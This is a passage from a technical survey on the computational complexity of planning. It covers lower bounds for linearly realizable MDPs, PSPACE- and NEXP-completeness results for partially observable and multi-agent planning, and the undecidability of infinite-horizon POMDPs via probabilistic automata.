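| 90% | 194 |
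| 99% | 1.7 |

Finding the sequence takes 50 bits of information, and the 90% guide supplies about 42 of them. General planning methods contribute only the remaining 8 or so, through search. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a 500-step problem would take about 10²³ tries with the same guide.

The independence of the errors matters a great deal. If a guide always makes the same recommendations and is wrong at the same five steps, following it repeatedly never succeeds. The planner has to search among the about 2.4 million sequences that differ from the recommended one in up to five places.

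The method in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) searches systematically, exploring states in order of their depth divided by the probability the guide assigns to the path leading there. It explores at most as many states before finding the reward as this ratio for the rewarded state, which is just under 10,000 in the 50-step example. The repeated tries take about the same number of steps on average, but can take much longer with bad luck.

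A reliable test of whether the planner is still on the right path is more useful here than a guide that recommends actions. In *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (2021), a search with a perfect test explores only the states on the path, which is 51 states for a depth of 50. Learned tests, however, make mistakes. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) considers a learned estimate of how promising a language model's partly written answer is. Small errors in the estimate can compound as the answer gets longer, but occasionally erasing some of the text and trying again limits the damage.

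### Knowing the form of the values but not the weights

So far the planner has had a heuristic from the start. More often it has only a general idea of what matters. A beginner at chess may know that the value of a position depends on how many pieces of each type the players have, but not that a queen is worth about nine pawns. In the usual formal version, the planner knows d features of every state and action, φ(s, a), and the action values are a weighted sum of them,

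Q(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s, a)

with unknown weights θ. If the horizon is a single step, the planner can estimate the weights from a modest number of samples, by ordinary regression. One might hope that the same works for long horizons, so that the number of samples depends on d and H only polynomially.

*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) showed that this fails if the weighted sum is only approximately right. The example is again a tree with one reward. At each level, the true value is 1 for the state on the rewarded path and 0 for all the others. Each state gets a random feature vector of length 1. About 28,000 dimensions are enough to fit 2⁵⁰ such vectors so close to perpendicular that the dot product of any two is within 0.1 of 0. If the weights at each level are the feature vector of the state on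 the rewarded path, the weighted sum is 1 for that state and within 0.1 of 0 for all the others.

A planner that had these weights would go straight to the reward. But the features are random and do not depend on where the reward is, so they don't help the planner find it. The search still takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ tries, even if the planner knows exactly where every action leads. Du and colleagues point out that nearly all choices of features make this tree hard.

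Knowing the form of the optimal policy can help even less. In the same tree, a single feature that is +1 for left and −1 for right can express the optimal policy exactly, with one weight per level whose sign gives the direction to take. But finding the 50 signs is the same as solving the original problem, unless the planner can watch an expert, in which case it learns them from one demonstration.

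Du and colleagues left open whether planning is easy when the action values are an exact weighted sum of the features. Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy had shown in 2013 that it is easy if both transitions and rewards are deterministic. The planner then chooses badly in at most d episodes, because it learns something new about the weights from each bad episode and there are only d weights.

*Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) proves that a small amount of randomness in the rewards is enough to make the exact case hard. In its construction, one secret action is the best in every state. Each action has its own vector, nearly perpendicular to all the others, and the weights contain the secret action's vector. Taking the secret action earns a reward and ends the game, while repeating an earlier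 action ends it with no reward. Any other action leads one level further down.

The values of the wrong actions must also match the weighted sum exactly. After a wrong action, the planner can still take the secret action one level later for a smaller reward, and Weisz and colleagues choose the features so that the weighted sum equals this reward. The rewards shrink by at least a third from each level to the next. At the bottom level, the values are so small that a wrong action gives a reward of 1 with a tiny probability and 0 otherwise.

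A planner can therefore identify the secret action in only two ways. It can try actions until it hits the right one, but the number of actions grows exponentially with the number of features, d. Or it can sample the bottom level until a reward appears, but these rewards become exponentially rarer as the horizon, H, grows. To prove that there is no other way, Weisz and colleagues compare the problem with a dummy version in which no action ever earns a reward. Until the planner takes the secret action or sees one of the rare rewards, its observations are identical in the two versions. The planner thus needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) simulator calls, which is exponential in either the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives the smaller number.

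With about 2,650 features, the construction can include a billion actions. At a horizon of 50, a wrong action at the bottom yields a reward less than once in a billion times. The proof implies that a planner that always comes within 0.07 of the optimal value needs at least 70 million simulator calls on average for some choice of the secret action. The simulator returns only next states and rewards. If it could return exact values, about 2,650 well-chosen queries would reveal all the weights.

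Weisz and colleagues acknowledge that their construction depends on a very large number of actions. Later work showed that a polynomial number of samples is enough with a small, fixed number of actions and an exact weighted sum. So a planner with few actions per step may be able to collect the data it needs, but it may still be unable to do the calculation.

### Enough data but too much computation

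Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, found problems of this kind. The problems have two or three actions per state and deterministic transitions, and the optimal values of both states and actions are exact weighted sums of known features. A planner with unlimited computing power needs only polynomially many samples to solve them. Yet no randomized algorithm can solve all of them in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms could solve every problem in NP quickly. Most theorists believe NP and RP differ.

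The proof turns a logical formula into an environment. Each clause of the formula has three variables, and at most one assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause. Each state is an assignment. The agent sees a clause that the current assignment violates, and each of its three actions flips one of the clause's variables. At least one of these flips brings the assignment closer to the solution, because the solution must give at least one of those variables a different value. Reaching the solution earns a large reward. An agent that runs out of time has a very small chance of a reward, so small that a fast algorithm will almost certainly never receive one.

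The optimal values depend on how many variables still differ from the solution. Kane and colleagues choose the rewards so that a moderate number of features can express this dependence, with weights that encode the solution. The clauses contain enough information to determine these weights, but finding them requires solving the formula, and nobody knows how to do that quickly in general. The planner is therefore limited by computation, not by a lack of data or an inaccurate model.

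Two stronger results lost their basis in October 2026. Kane and colleagues had also proved that these problems need quasipolynomial time, meaning d to a power that grows roughly like log d. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) raised this to a bound exponential in the number of features and the horizon. Both proofs assume that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying formulas with three variables per clause.

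That assumption is a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both have been refuted. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm. The first result of Kane and colleagues is unaffected, because it assumes only that NP and RP differ.

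Part of the quasipolynomial result may also be recoverable if the false assumption is replaced with a weaker one that nobody has refuted. A planner faster than the quasipolynomial bound would solve formulas with at most one solution in time 2^O(n/log n), which is still faster than OpenAI's algorithm. The refutation has no effect on real planners. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

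### Stronger assumptions that make planning fast

The standard way to learn the weights is to work backward from the last step, using each step's fitted values to fit the step before. Weisz and colleagues show that with d features, the error can grow by a factor of about √(2d) at each step. With 100 features, the bound on the error grows by a factor of hundreds of billions over ten steps.

A planner can avoid this if the values of every policy, not only the optimal one, are weighted sums of the features. It can pick a policy, run it to the end from well-chosen states, and add up the actual rewards. These totals measure the policy's values directly, so errors from later steps don't multiply at earlier ones. The planner fits the weights, improves the policy and repeats, as in policy iteration. This takes polynomially many simulator calls and polynomial time, however many states there are.

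The requirement on the policies is hard to relax. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) shows that planning is NP-hard if the weighted sum holds only for policies that always take the action with the highest score on some weighted sum of features. A second theorem in the paper, about policies that choose randomly in proportion to such scores, relied on the refuted assumption about 3-SAT.

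A list of candidate policies doesn't guarantee efficient planning either. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) cites an earlier proof that finding a policy about as good as the best on the list can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon. This holds even if the agent can restart from a broad range of states, although the proof allows for lists that leave out the optimal policy.

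An agent acting in the real world usually can't return to an earlier state and try again. It has to learn from past experience, which shows how well its old policy performed and becomes outdated once the policy changes. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) solves this problem for deterministic transitions, again assuming that every policy's values are weighted sums of the features. The algorithm stops changing the policy in states that resemble ones it has explored thoroughly. From each episode, it records only the reward that follows the last unfamiliar state. The policy is frozen in every state the agent visits after that point, so the record remains valid. After T episodes, the average loss per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. Earlier methods for this problem needed either a simulator or an intractable calculation.

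Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo (2026), in *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions*, obtain a similar result from a different assumption. They assume that applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of the features. The backward method depends on this property. Ke and colleagues point out that adding features can break it, so giving the agent more information about each state may make its problem harder. With random transitions, polynomial-time algorithms exist under this assumption when the number of actions is small and fixed, but the general case remains open.

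## Finite-horizon planning with hidden states is PSPACE-complete

The planners so far could all observe the current state. When the state is hidden, planning becomes hard even if the model fits in a small table and the horizon is short. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that deciding whether some policy earns an expected total reward of at least K is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden and the horizon is no longer than the number of states.

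### The reduction from quantified formulas

A quantified Boolean formula adds "there is" and "for all" to an ordinary logical formula, as in this example:

there is x such that for all y, (x or y) and (not x or not y)

Each part in brackets is a clause, and all the clauses have to be true. The formula describes a game in which two players set the variables in order. The first player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make every clause true, while the second sets the "for all" variables and tries to make some clause false. The formula is true exactly when the first player has a strategy that always wins. Deciding whether a quantified formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

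The reduction puts the agent in the role of the first player and replaces the second with coin flips:

1. The environment draws one clause at random and keeps it hidden from the agent.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent's action sets each "there is" variable. A coin flip sets each "for all" variable, and the agent sees the result.
3. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 if it is false.

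The state consists of the hidden clause, the number of the next variable, and whether the clause is already true. It does not need to include the values of earlier variables, because the environment checks only one clause. A formula with 100 clauses and 50 variables therefore gives a POMDP with only about 10,000 states, although there are 2⁵⁰ possible assignments.

If the formula is true, the agent can follow the winning strategy, which makes every clause true whatever the coins show, so it always succeeds. If the formula is false, then for every policy, some sequence of coin flips leaves a clause false. With m clauses and u coin flips, that sequence and clause come up together with probability 1/(m × 2ᵘ), so the agent fails at least that often. The formula is therefore true exactly when some policy always succeeds. A planner that could quickly answer the question for K = 1 could quickly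 decide every quantified formula, and P would equal PSPACE.

The example formula gives a POMDP with nine states. If the agent sets x to true, the first clause is true whatever y is, but the second is true only if y comes up false. Since each clause is equally likely to be the hidden one, the agent succeeds with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Setting x to false also gives ¾, with the clauses exchanged. No policy does better, so the formula is false.

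Either of two changes would raise the agent's probability of success to 1. If the agent could see the clause, it would set x to true for the first clause and to false for the second. If it could set x after seeing y, it would choose the opposite of y, which makes both clauses true. The original agent has to use the same value of x for both clauses and both values of y.

The hidden clause also explains the difference from the previous two sections. If the agent could see the clause, it would see the whole state, and a planner could solve the 10,000-state problem by working backward from the end.

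### Why polynomial memory is enough

The problem also belongs to PSPACE if a planner can solve it with polynomial memory, however long it takes. The planner can find the best expected reward after any history by trying each action in turn. For each action, it goes through the possible observations, finds the best expected reward after each longer history in the same way, and averages the results. It keeps the highest average and erases everything else.

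This planner works on one history at a time. It has to store only that history's actions and observations and a few running totals for each step, and it can recompute the belief state from the history when needed. The probabilities get longer as the planner multiplies them, but the product of 50 ten-digit numbers has at most 500 digits.

The running time grows much faster than the memory. For a formula with 25 variables of each kind, the planner has to consider 2⁵⁰ combinations of values, which takes about 19 minutes at 10¹² combinations per second. With 50 of each kind, the memory roughly doubles but the time rises to 40 billion years. This exponential growth in the number of histories is called the curse of history, and practical POMDP solvers try to avoid it.

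The planner also never writes out its policy, which might not fit in memory. After 25 coin flips, a policy may need different actions for many of the 33 million possible results. If the horizon can be exponentially longer than the POMDP's description, even a single history may not fit, and the argument no longer works.

### Preparing in advance

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* also considers an agent that can do any amount of computation before it acts, but then has only polynomial memory and polynomial time to choose its actions. The paper shows that even this agent most likely cannot follow an optimal policy in every POMDP.

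Some POMDPs probably have no optimal controller that is both short enough to write down and fast enough to run. If every POMDP had one, then by the reduction, a quantified formula would be true exactly when some such controller makes every clause true for all results of the coin flips. That statement has one "there is" followed by one "for all", however many times the two alternate in the original formula, so every problem in PSPACE could be stated with a single alternation. Most theorists believe that this is false and that each further alternation allows harder problems.

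Developers train an agent by doing a great deal of computation in advance and storing what it produces in the weights of a network, which then chooses each action fairly quickly. The result implies that, for some environments with small and perfectly known models, no network of moderate size can act optimally, however long developers train it. A better training algorithm would not help, because an optimal policy would be too large to store or too slow to use. This cannot happen in a fully observed MDP written as a table, because an optimal policy for a finite horizon needs only one action for each state and time step.

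The same limit applies to heuristics, since an agent that could quickly compute the exact value of every belief state could act optimally. Some environments therefore most likely have no compact, fast heuristic that gives exact values, even for an agent with a correct model and unlimited time to prepare. The result limits only agents that act quickly, so an agent could still search for a long time before each action.

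These conclusions concern the worst case, and many environments do have compact optimal policies, such as counting the sounds in the tiger problem.

### Agents that observe nothing

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also proved that planning is NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. A policy is then a list of actions, one for each step. A planner that guesses the right list can check it in polynomial time by updating the probability of each state after each action. To prove hardness, one can again hide a random clause but let the agent set every variable. The agent can then succeed with certainty exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

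The complexity of planning rises and then falls as the agent sees more. Planning is NP-complete with no observations, PSPACE-complete with partial observations, and in P when the agent sees the full state. Extra observations never lower the reward of an optimal policy, since the agent can ignore them, but they can make that policy much longer, because it must include an action for each possible series of observations.

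*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine et al., 2026) locates this rise more precisely. Suppose that at each step the agent sees the full state with some known probability and otherwise sees nothing. Its belief depends only on the last state it saw and the actions it has taken since. An optimal policy needs one entry for each combination of last state seen, time of seeing it and current time, which is fewer than 1.3 million entries for 1,000 states and 50 steps. Planning with this kind of observation is NP-complete.

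If the agent instead receives partial clues whenever it does not see the full state, the problem is PSPACE-hard again, even if it sees the full state half the time. The agent may never see the full state during a run, and an optimal policy has to act correctly in that case too. But in a run of 50 steps, the probability of this is only about 10⁻¹⁵. An agent that acted badly in such runs would lose almost nothing, so the proof does not settle whether finding a nearly optimal policy is hard.

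Bovy and colleagues also cover environments with deterministic transitions and observations, where only the starting state is uncertain. This case is NP-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. Under a fixed policy, each starting state leads to exactly one history, so with 1,000 possible starting states, a policy needs to cover at most 1,000 histories. Policies become long because they must cover the chance events that the agent sees along the way.

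### Which easier goals help

The table below gives the complexity of variants in which the agent settles for a simple or nearly optimal policy, faces several possible models, or has a partner with different observations. Unless otherwise noted, the model is written out as a table, the horizon is at most polynomial in the model's size, and the question is whether some allowed policy earns an expected total reward of at least K. The class ∃R contains the problems that reduce to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It contains NP and is contained in PSPACE.

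| What the agent observes | Allowed policies and goal | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | Any policy | P-complete |
| Nothing | Any policy | NP-complete |
| The full state with a known probability at each step, otherwise nothing | Any policy | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with deterministic transitions and observations | Any policy | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Any policy | PSPACE-complete |
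| Part of the state | Policies that use only the current observation and do not randomize | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | Policies that use only the current observation and the time | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with no negative rewards | Any policy; compute the optimal value to within a fixed percentage | In polynomial time if and only if P = PSPACE |
| Nothing, with an infinite horizon and discounting | One fixed set of action probabilities for all steps | NP-hard and in PSPACE |
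| The full state, with several possible models | Any policy; reach K in the worst model | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state, with several possible models | Any policy; reach K in the worst model | PSPACE-complete |
| Part of the state, with several possible models | Policies that use only the current observation and the time; reach K in the worst model | ∃R-complete |
| A separate part of the state for each of two or more agents | Any policy for each agent, based on its own history | NEXP-complete |

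### Policies with little memory

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. It is easy to write down, and a planner can quickly calculate how well it does. Michael Littman and later Mundhenk and colleagues proved that finding the best one is NP-complete.

Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011) sketch the proof in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2001. The environment goes through an ordinary formula clause by clause, presenting one variable at a time, and the agent gives each variable a value. The agent sees the variable's name but not the clause. If an answer makes the clause true, the environment moves to the next clause. If no answer does, the agent fails. A memoryless agent gives the same answer each time a variable comes up, so it can succeed only if the formula has a solution.

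Forbidding memory turns an easy planning problem into an NP-complete one. In the same environment, an agent with memory could keep track of which clause it was in and give whatever answer suited that clause. If the clauses were "x" and "not x", it would answer true the first time and false the second.

The agent may also lose reward. In the tiger problem, an agent that knows only the last sound can do no better than listen at every step, which earns −1 per step. An agent that counts the sounds earns about 1.08 per step.

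Lusena and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a memoryless policy at least as good as the average memoryless policy. In the environment that leads the agent through a formula, every policy scores either 1 or 0. If the formula has a solution, the average is above 0, so a policy must solve the formula to score at least the average. A randomly picked policy matches the average in expectation but may still score 0.

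Randomized policies can do better than deterministic ones when memory is limited, but finding the best one is hard even for the simplest kind. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) shows this for an agent that observes and remembers nothing and chooses its action with the same probabilities at every step. With ten actions, the policy consists of ten numbers. A deterministic agent of this kind would repeat a single action forever, so a planner could find the best policy by trying each action.

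One can picture their environment as a social network. At each step the agent names a member, and it is penalized if it named the same person or one of that person's friends the step before. If the agent knows of ten members, no two of whom are friends, it can name each with probability 1/10 and be penalized a tenth of the time. A theorem by Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that the best policy spreads its choices evenly over the largest such group. The lowest possible penalty therefore determines the size of that group, which is NP-hard to find even if every member has exactly three friends. If the agent could remember one name, it could alternate between two people who are not friends and avoid the penalty from then on.

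The controller problem may be harder than the NP-complete ones. Vlassis and colleagues show that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers is at most a given whole number. The sum can be so close to that number that a computer needs a great many digits to tell them apart. When they wrote, nobody had proved that this comparison is in NP, and they could place the controller problem only in PSPACE. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on Lance Fortnow's website, includes a tighter bound for a broader class of statements about real numbers, which puts the controller problem in the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE based on counting solutions.

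### Guaranteed approximation

The original reduction proves little about nearly optimal planning. With 100 clauses and 25 coin flips, an agent facing a false formula may still succeed with probability up to 1 − 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. An algorithm that computed the optimal value to within a millionth could not distinguish this from certain success, so the reduction does not rule out a fast algorithm with that accuracy.

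Lusena and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, no polynomial-time algorithm can always compute the value of the best policy to within any fixed percentage, unless P = PSPACE. Even a polynomial-time algorithm that guaranteed only 1% of the optimal value would prove the two classes equal.

Their proof starts from Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, which implies that any problem in PSPACE can be turned into a formula game against coin flips with a large gap. If the answer is yes, some strategy almost always wins, and if the answer is no, every strategy almost always loses. Using this gap requires the environment to check the whole formula instead of one random clause, but it cannot store the values of all the variables because that would take exponentially many states.

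The solution is to make the agent repeat its answers. After all the variables have values, the environment goes through the formula and asks the agent for each value again. It has secretly recorded the value of one randomly chosen variable. An agent that changes an answer to make the formula true may go undetected, but it risks changing the one the environment recorded. Lusena and colleagues then run many copies of the game in sequence. An agent caught cheating in one copy earns nothing in that copy or any later one.

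With k copies, n variables and a losing probability of 2⁻ᶜ in Shamir's game, the agent can earn at least k(1 − 2⁻ᶜ) if the answer is yes and at most k2⁻ᶜ + 2n if it is no. For 50 variables, 10,000 copies and c = 10, these bounds are about 9,990 and 110. An algorithm that always found at least 2% of the optimal value would return at least 199 in the first case and at most 110 in the second, so its output would distinguish yes from no.

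Finding a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum, such as 5 points, is no easier if rewards can be arbitrarily large. A planner could multiply all the rewards by a million and find a policy within 5 points of the new optimum. Under the original rewards, that policy would be within 5 millionths of a point of the optimum.

The large gap lets us extend the argument about preparing in advance to policies that are far from optimal. Suppose every POMDP had a short, fast controller that earned at least 2% of the optimal value. One could then check a yes answer to any problem in PSPACE by running the proposed controller many times in a simulator and averaging its rewards. Most theorists believe that no quick check like this exists for all of PSPACE, which would mean that some POMDPs have no such controller for training to store in a network.

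Lusena and colleagues conclude that developers should not waste time seeking an algorithm that is both fast and guaranteed to come close to optimal on every POMDP. They add that fast algorithms may still find nearly optimal policies in many cases, and that testing them may be the best way to find out. Guarantees are also possible for some restricted environments. They cite a 1996 result by Dima Burago, Michel de Rougemont and Anatol Slissenko showing that if each observation is compatible with at most a fixed number of states, a planner can efficiently approximate the highest achievable probability of reaching a goal to within any fixed margin.

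### Several possible environments

An agent may know that one of several models is correct but not which one. If it can assign a probability to each model, it faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes which model is correct. Without such probabilities, it may look for the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the models.

Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete for multi-environment POMDPs, just as it is for a single POMDP. Their algorithm also significantly outperformed the only earlier one on standard test problems.

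Having several models matters more for an agent that sees the full state. Its planning problem is in P with one model but PSPACE-complete with several. Bovy and colleagues show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if the models differ only in how they label the states.

Their proof again uses a random clause. Each state is labeled with a clause number, but every model shifts the numbers by a different amount, so the label 1 may stand for any of the clauses. A policy that succeeds in every model has to respond to that label in a way that works for all the clauses. The agent sees a different label for every state but doesn't know which clause the label stands for.

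This result connects two of the bottlenecks that the report began with, a lack of accurate probabilities and a lack of computation. An agent that sees the state can plan in polynomial time if it has one correct table, but it may be unable to if it has a short list of candidate tables, because it has to plan for all of them at once. Better knowledge of the environment can therefore reduce the computation needed for planning.

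With several models, an agent may do best to randomize. Suppose it acts twice without seeing anything. One model rewards it for going left both times, and the other for going right both times. Any fixed plan earns nothing in at least one of the models. If the agent flips a coin once and follows the result for both steps, it succeeds half the time in either model. If it cannot remember the result, it has to randomize separately at each step and can guarantee success only a quarter of the time.

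More memory makes planning easier here and also lets the agent earn more reward. Bovy and colleagues prove that for agents that observe nothing, the problem is NP-complete if the agent has at least as many memory states as there are models. The agent can then choose one of a few action sequences at random and remember its choice. If the agent is limited to 99% as many memory states as models, the problem is ∃R-complete. The planner then has to find the best way to combine random choices that the agent cannot fully coordinate.

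### Teams with separate observations

Planning for a team is harder still. In the model of Bernstein and colleagues, two or more agents receive the same reward, but each acts on the history of its own observations. Examples include robots playing soccer and controllers at different points of a power grid. Deciding whether some combination of policies earns at least K is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states, so the problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. If EXP and NEXP differ, the worst cases take more than exponential time.

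The result holds even if the agents could work out the exact state by combining their latest observations. If they could combine them at every step, they would face an ordinary MDP, which a planner can solve in polynomial time. The hardness in this case comes entirely from the limits on their communication.

The low-memory method for a single agent fails for a team. With one agent, the planner can choose the best action after one history, erase its work and go on to the next. With two agents, the best action after one agent's history depends on what the other will do after every history it may have had, and those choices depend in turn on what the first agent would do after its other histories. The planner therefore has to make exponentially many choices fit together. A nondeterministic machine could guess both complete policies and check them in exponential time, which puts the problem in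 NEXP.

The hardness proof uses a tiling puzzle that is NEXP-complete. The puzzle specifies the size of a square board, a set of tile types, and which types may lie next to or above one another. The question is whether tiles can cover the board without breaking these rules. A board with 2²⁰ squares on each side has about 10¹² squares, but writing down its size takes only 21 binary digits.

In the planning problem, the environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent about one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. The agents lose if they name different tiles for the same square or incompatible tiles for neighboring squares. Neither knows the other's square, so they can be sure of not losing only if they agree in advance on one correct tiling of the whole board and both answer from it. A planner that controlled both agents and saw both squares would only need to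 name two compatible tiles.

The environment cannot store the two squares either, since there are too many possibilities. Bernstein and colleagues use a trick similar to the one Lusena and colleagues used. The environment stores one randomly chosen bit of each position, then makes the agents repeat their positions one bit at a time while it checks whether the squares are the same or adjacent. An agent that misstates its position risks a penalty, because it does not know which bit the environment stored.

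Some puzzles have a simple solution. If there are two colors and the only rule is that neighboring tiles must have different colors, the agents can agree on a checkerboard pattern, and each can work out its color from its own position.

Regular communication also helps, but the benefit falls quickly as agents communicate less often. Bernstein and colleagues cite a 1982 algorithm by Kai Hsu and Steven Marcus that is tractable if the agents share their information at every step. A later method allows them to share it only every few steps, but the number of states involved grows doubly exponentially with the interval between exchanges.

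## Infinite-horizon planning with hidden states is undecidable

With a finite horizon, a planner can always find the best policy by trying all of them, even if this takes billions of years. With an infinite horizon, there are infinitely many policies to try. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proved that no algorithm can answer the basic planning question for every infinite-horizon POMDP. The result, first published in 1999, answered a question that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had left open in 1987.

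The theorem covers several versions of the question. No algorithm can take any POMDP and any threshold K and always decide whether some policy does one of the following:

- reaches a goal with probability above K
- earns an expected total reward above K, with or without discounting
- earns an average reward per step above K
- avoids a set of bad states forever with probability above K

As with the earlier theorems, the planner has a complete and correct model.

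### An agent that sees nothing

The undecidability proof uses only agents that never observe anything useful, so a plan is a list of actions. Finding the best list is NP-complete when the horizon is short, but with an infinite horizon the list can have any length.

Computer scientists had studied the same problem since the 1960s as a question about probabilistic finite automata. A probabilistic finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads a string of symbols one at a time. After each symbol it moves to a random state, with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the current state. It accepts the string if it ends in one of certain states, called accepting states. If we call the symbols actions and the accepting states goals, the automaton is a POMDP in which every observation is the same.

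Rote (2024), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable*, writes the probability that the automaton accepts the string a₁a₂…aₘ as a product of matrices,

π M(a₁) M(a₂) … M(aₘ) f

where π is a row of starting probabilities, M(a) is the table of transition probabilities for symbol a, and f is a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for each of the others. The emptiness problem asks whether any string makes this product larger than a given threshold.

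Suppose the robot from the start of the report, on its row of four squares, has no sensor, and its goal is to finish on the third square from the west. The list "east, east, west" gets it there with probability 0.52, and ten moves east followed by one west raise this to 0.80. No list can exceed 0.90, because the last move goes the wrong way a tenth of the time. This short argument rules out infinitely many lists, but no algorithm can find such an argument in every case that needs one.

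Rote traces the first proof that the emptiness problem is undecidable to Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda in 1969. The problem is undecidable even for small automata. Rote describes one with 11 states and 53 symbols in which only the starting probabilities vary, and a later construction needs just 7 states and 5 symbols. The whole model fits on a few pages, so the curse of dimensionality does not explain the undecidability.

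### How a plan can encode a computation

The halting problem is to decide whether a given program ever stops. In 1936, Alan Turing used diagonalization, the method that also separates P from EXP, to prove that no algorithm can do this for every program.

To prove that planning is undecidable, a theorist turns any program into an environment in which the agent can succeed if and only if the program halts. Rote explains a version of the proof that Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched in 1989. The proof uses a simple computer with a finite list of instructions and two counters. At each step the computer checks which counters are at zero, changes each counter by at most 1, and moves to another instruction. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such a computer can carry out any computation, though extremely slowly.

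The agent's task is to write a record of the machine's run from start to halt, adding one symbol with each action. For each step, the record contains as many 0s as the first counter's value, as many 1s as the second counter's value, and a letter for the current instruction.

The environment has to check the record, but it has only a fixed number of states. That is enough to check that the instructions follow one another correctly and that the run ends by halting. It is not enough to check the counters directly, because they can grow larger than any number the environment can store. The environment checks them with coin flips that the agent never sees:

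1. **Compare two blocks of symbols.** Suppose that a counter should stay the same, so the two blocks that represent it should have equal length. The environment flips two "different" coins and two "same" coins. It flips one "different" coin twice for each symbol in the first block and the other twice for each symbol in the second. It flips both "same" coins once for each symbol in either block. If a "different" coin comes up heads every time and neither "same" coin does, the verdict is "different". In the reverse case it is "same". Usually there is no verdict.
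2. **Combine the comparisons.** The environment compares all the consecutive counter values in the record in this way. If every verdict is "same", it counts the record as correct. If every verdict is "different", it counts the record as incorrect. Otherwise it ignores the result.
3. **Repeat.** The agent writes out the same record again and again. The environment accepts as soon as it has counted the record as correct once, and rejects if it counts ten incorrect ones first.

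If both blocks have 16 symbols, the environment flips every coin 32 times, and the two verdicts are equally likely. If the blocks have 10 and 22 symbols, it flips the "same" coins 32 times each but one "different" coin only 20 times. That coin is far more likely to come up heads every time, so "different" is about 2,000 times as likely as "same". When the lengths are closer, the environment also tracks their difference modulo 12, which detects every mismatch that is not a multiple of 12.

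The environment is therefore equally likely to count an accurate record as correct or incorrect. The probability of ten incorrect results before a correct one is 1/1,024, so an agent that repeats the record often enough succeeds with probability above 0.99. If the machine never halts, any record in which it halts contains an error. An incorrect result is then at least 2,048 times as likely as a correct one, so whatever the agent writes, it fails with probability at least 0.99.

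An algorithm that could decide whether some plan succeeds more than half the time would thus solve the halting problem.

The plans can be very long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps takes about 5 × 4^(m²) repetitions, which is about 5.6 × 10¹⁵ for five steps and 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten.

### Discounted rewards

As in sparse sampling, a planner with discounted rewards can stop looking ahead after a certain number of steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, rewards after step n add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the total value. With γ = 0.95 and an acceptable error of 0.01, 149 steps are enough. A planner can therefore approximate the value of any discounted POMDP to any accuracy by solving a finite-horizon problem.

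That problem may still be far too large. With two actions and two observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by four, so 149 steps give about 5 × 10⁸⁹ histories. Each further decimal digit of accuracy adds 45 steps, which multiplies the number of histories by about 10²⁷. With a discount factor of 0.99, the horizon grows to 917 steps. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes scalability as the remaining difficulty with discounted rewards.

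A planner can usually answer threshold questions in the same way. If the threshold K is 12 and the planner finds that the optimal value is within 0.01 of 12.3, the answer is yes. If the estimate is too close to 12 to decide, the planner can extend the horizon and try again. This process runs forever only if the optimal value is exactly 12, and such ties are the only reason the discounted problem is undecidable.

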